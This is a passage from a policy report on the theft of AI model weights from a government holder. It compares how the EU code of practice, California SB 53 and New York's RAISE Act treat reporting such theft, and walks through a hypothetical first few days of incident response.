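Legal action is slower, and although existing laws against hacking and trade-secret theft presumably cover stolen weights, they are hard to enforce against a foreign state. Some recent proposals in Congress focus on imitation rather than the theft of weights. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* described a draft bill that would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that copy American models through improper queries, and consider sanctions against them.

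### Who has to report a theft

The clearest reporting duty is in the EU's voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers who sign the code to send a first report within five days of learning, or suspecting "with reasonable likelihood", that someone has exfiltrated a model's weights. Exfiltration includes access or transfer by any unauthorised person, even if nobody has been hurt.

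The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the developer's response. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. A theft can count as resolved while the thief still has the weights, because the code only requires developers to rectify the harm "if possible" and to assess and reduce the remaining risks.

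The code is voluntary, but it is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act's binding duty to report serious incidents. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

American state laws have a large gap in how they cover weight theft. In California, it counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury (Mayer Brown, 2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same test (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered theft without any injury if there was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. That version would have been much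 more useful here because a warning is most valuable before anyone gets hurt.

| | Who reports | When weight theft counts | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Developers who signed it | Any unauthorised access or transfer | 5 days |
| California SB 53 | Developers | If it causes death or bodily injury | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers | If it causes death or bodily injury | 72 hours |
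| US federal rules | No specific public duty found | – | – |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a theft that hasn't hurt anyone doesn't meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so the shorter deadline may not help.

None of these rules requires a government holder to tell the developer. In New York, only a "person" can be a developer, and the definition covers only nongovernmental bodies. Federal agencies have general duties to report serious break-ins within the government, but no public federal rule seems to require them to notify the company whose model they lost. The unpublished framework or CAISI's agreements might contain such a requirement. If they don't, the developer should insist on one before sharing the weights.

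### The first days after a suspected theft

Suppose an agency has held the 1.8-trillion-weight model from the earlier example for 12 days when its staff find that somebody unlocked the weights at three in the morning. The agency will probably notice before the developer does, because it has the logs. The developer might notice first only if the file appeared online or another holder reported a similar attack.

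**The first day.** The agency cuts the outbound link, suspends the accounts involved and counts its disks. It also stops any planned deletion, because destroying the disks would destroy the evidence. Its security office calls in the government's investigators and tells someone at the developer who has a security clearance.

The investigators may want to delay that call so they can watch the suspect. This could help them catch a spy, but it gives the thief more time to use the model before anyone prepares. A sensible agreement would require a short notice within 24 hours, saying only that the agency may have lost the copy and which version it was. The agency could leave out its secret tasks and the suspect's identity.

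On the second and third days, the developer stops issuing keys for that copy and checks its own systems and the other holders for the same flaw. The agency works out how much could have left. If its link allowed 4 gigabytes a day, at most 48 gigabytes went out that way in 12 days. This is about 43% of the file at the extreme 1/32 compression, and less than a fifth of the 260-gigabyte version, for which there is better evidence. So the thief can't have sent the whole model over the link unless they raised the cap, but if a disk is missing, the whole model could have left on it.

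**The fourth and fifth days.** If theft still looks likely, the developer starts warning software makers and searching for flaws without waiting for proof. If it has signed the EU code, its first report is due five days after it learned of the theft or had good reason to suspect it. American secrecy rules might forbid it from sharing what the agency said. The code allows redactions needed to comply with EU law and lets developers report after the deadline in "exceptional circumstances", but it isn't clear whether either exception would cover American secrets. The developer should settle this with both governments before it shares a model.

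During these days, the developer can check its own records, including the hash and mark of the file it sent and the times it released any keys. If the agency agreed to keep a separate log of access to the weights, the developer can read that too. The developer can't independently inspect the classified network's traffic, interview the staff or confirm that the agency has found every backup. The developer's cleared employees could examine some of this on site, but the agency would decide what they saw, and they might not be allowed to tell their own managers what they found.
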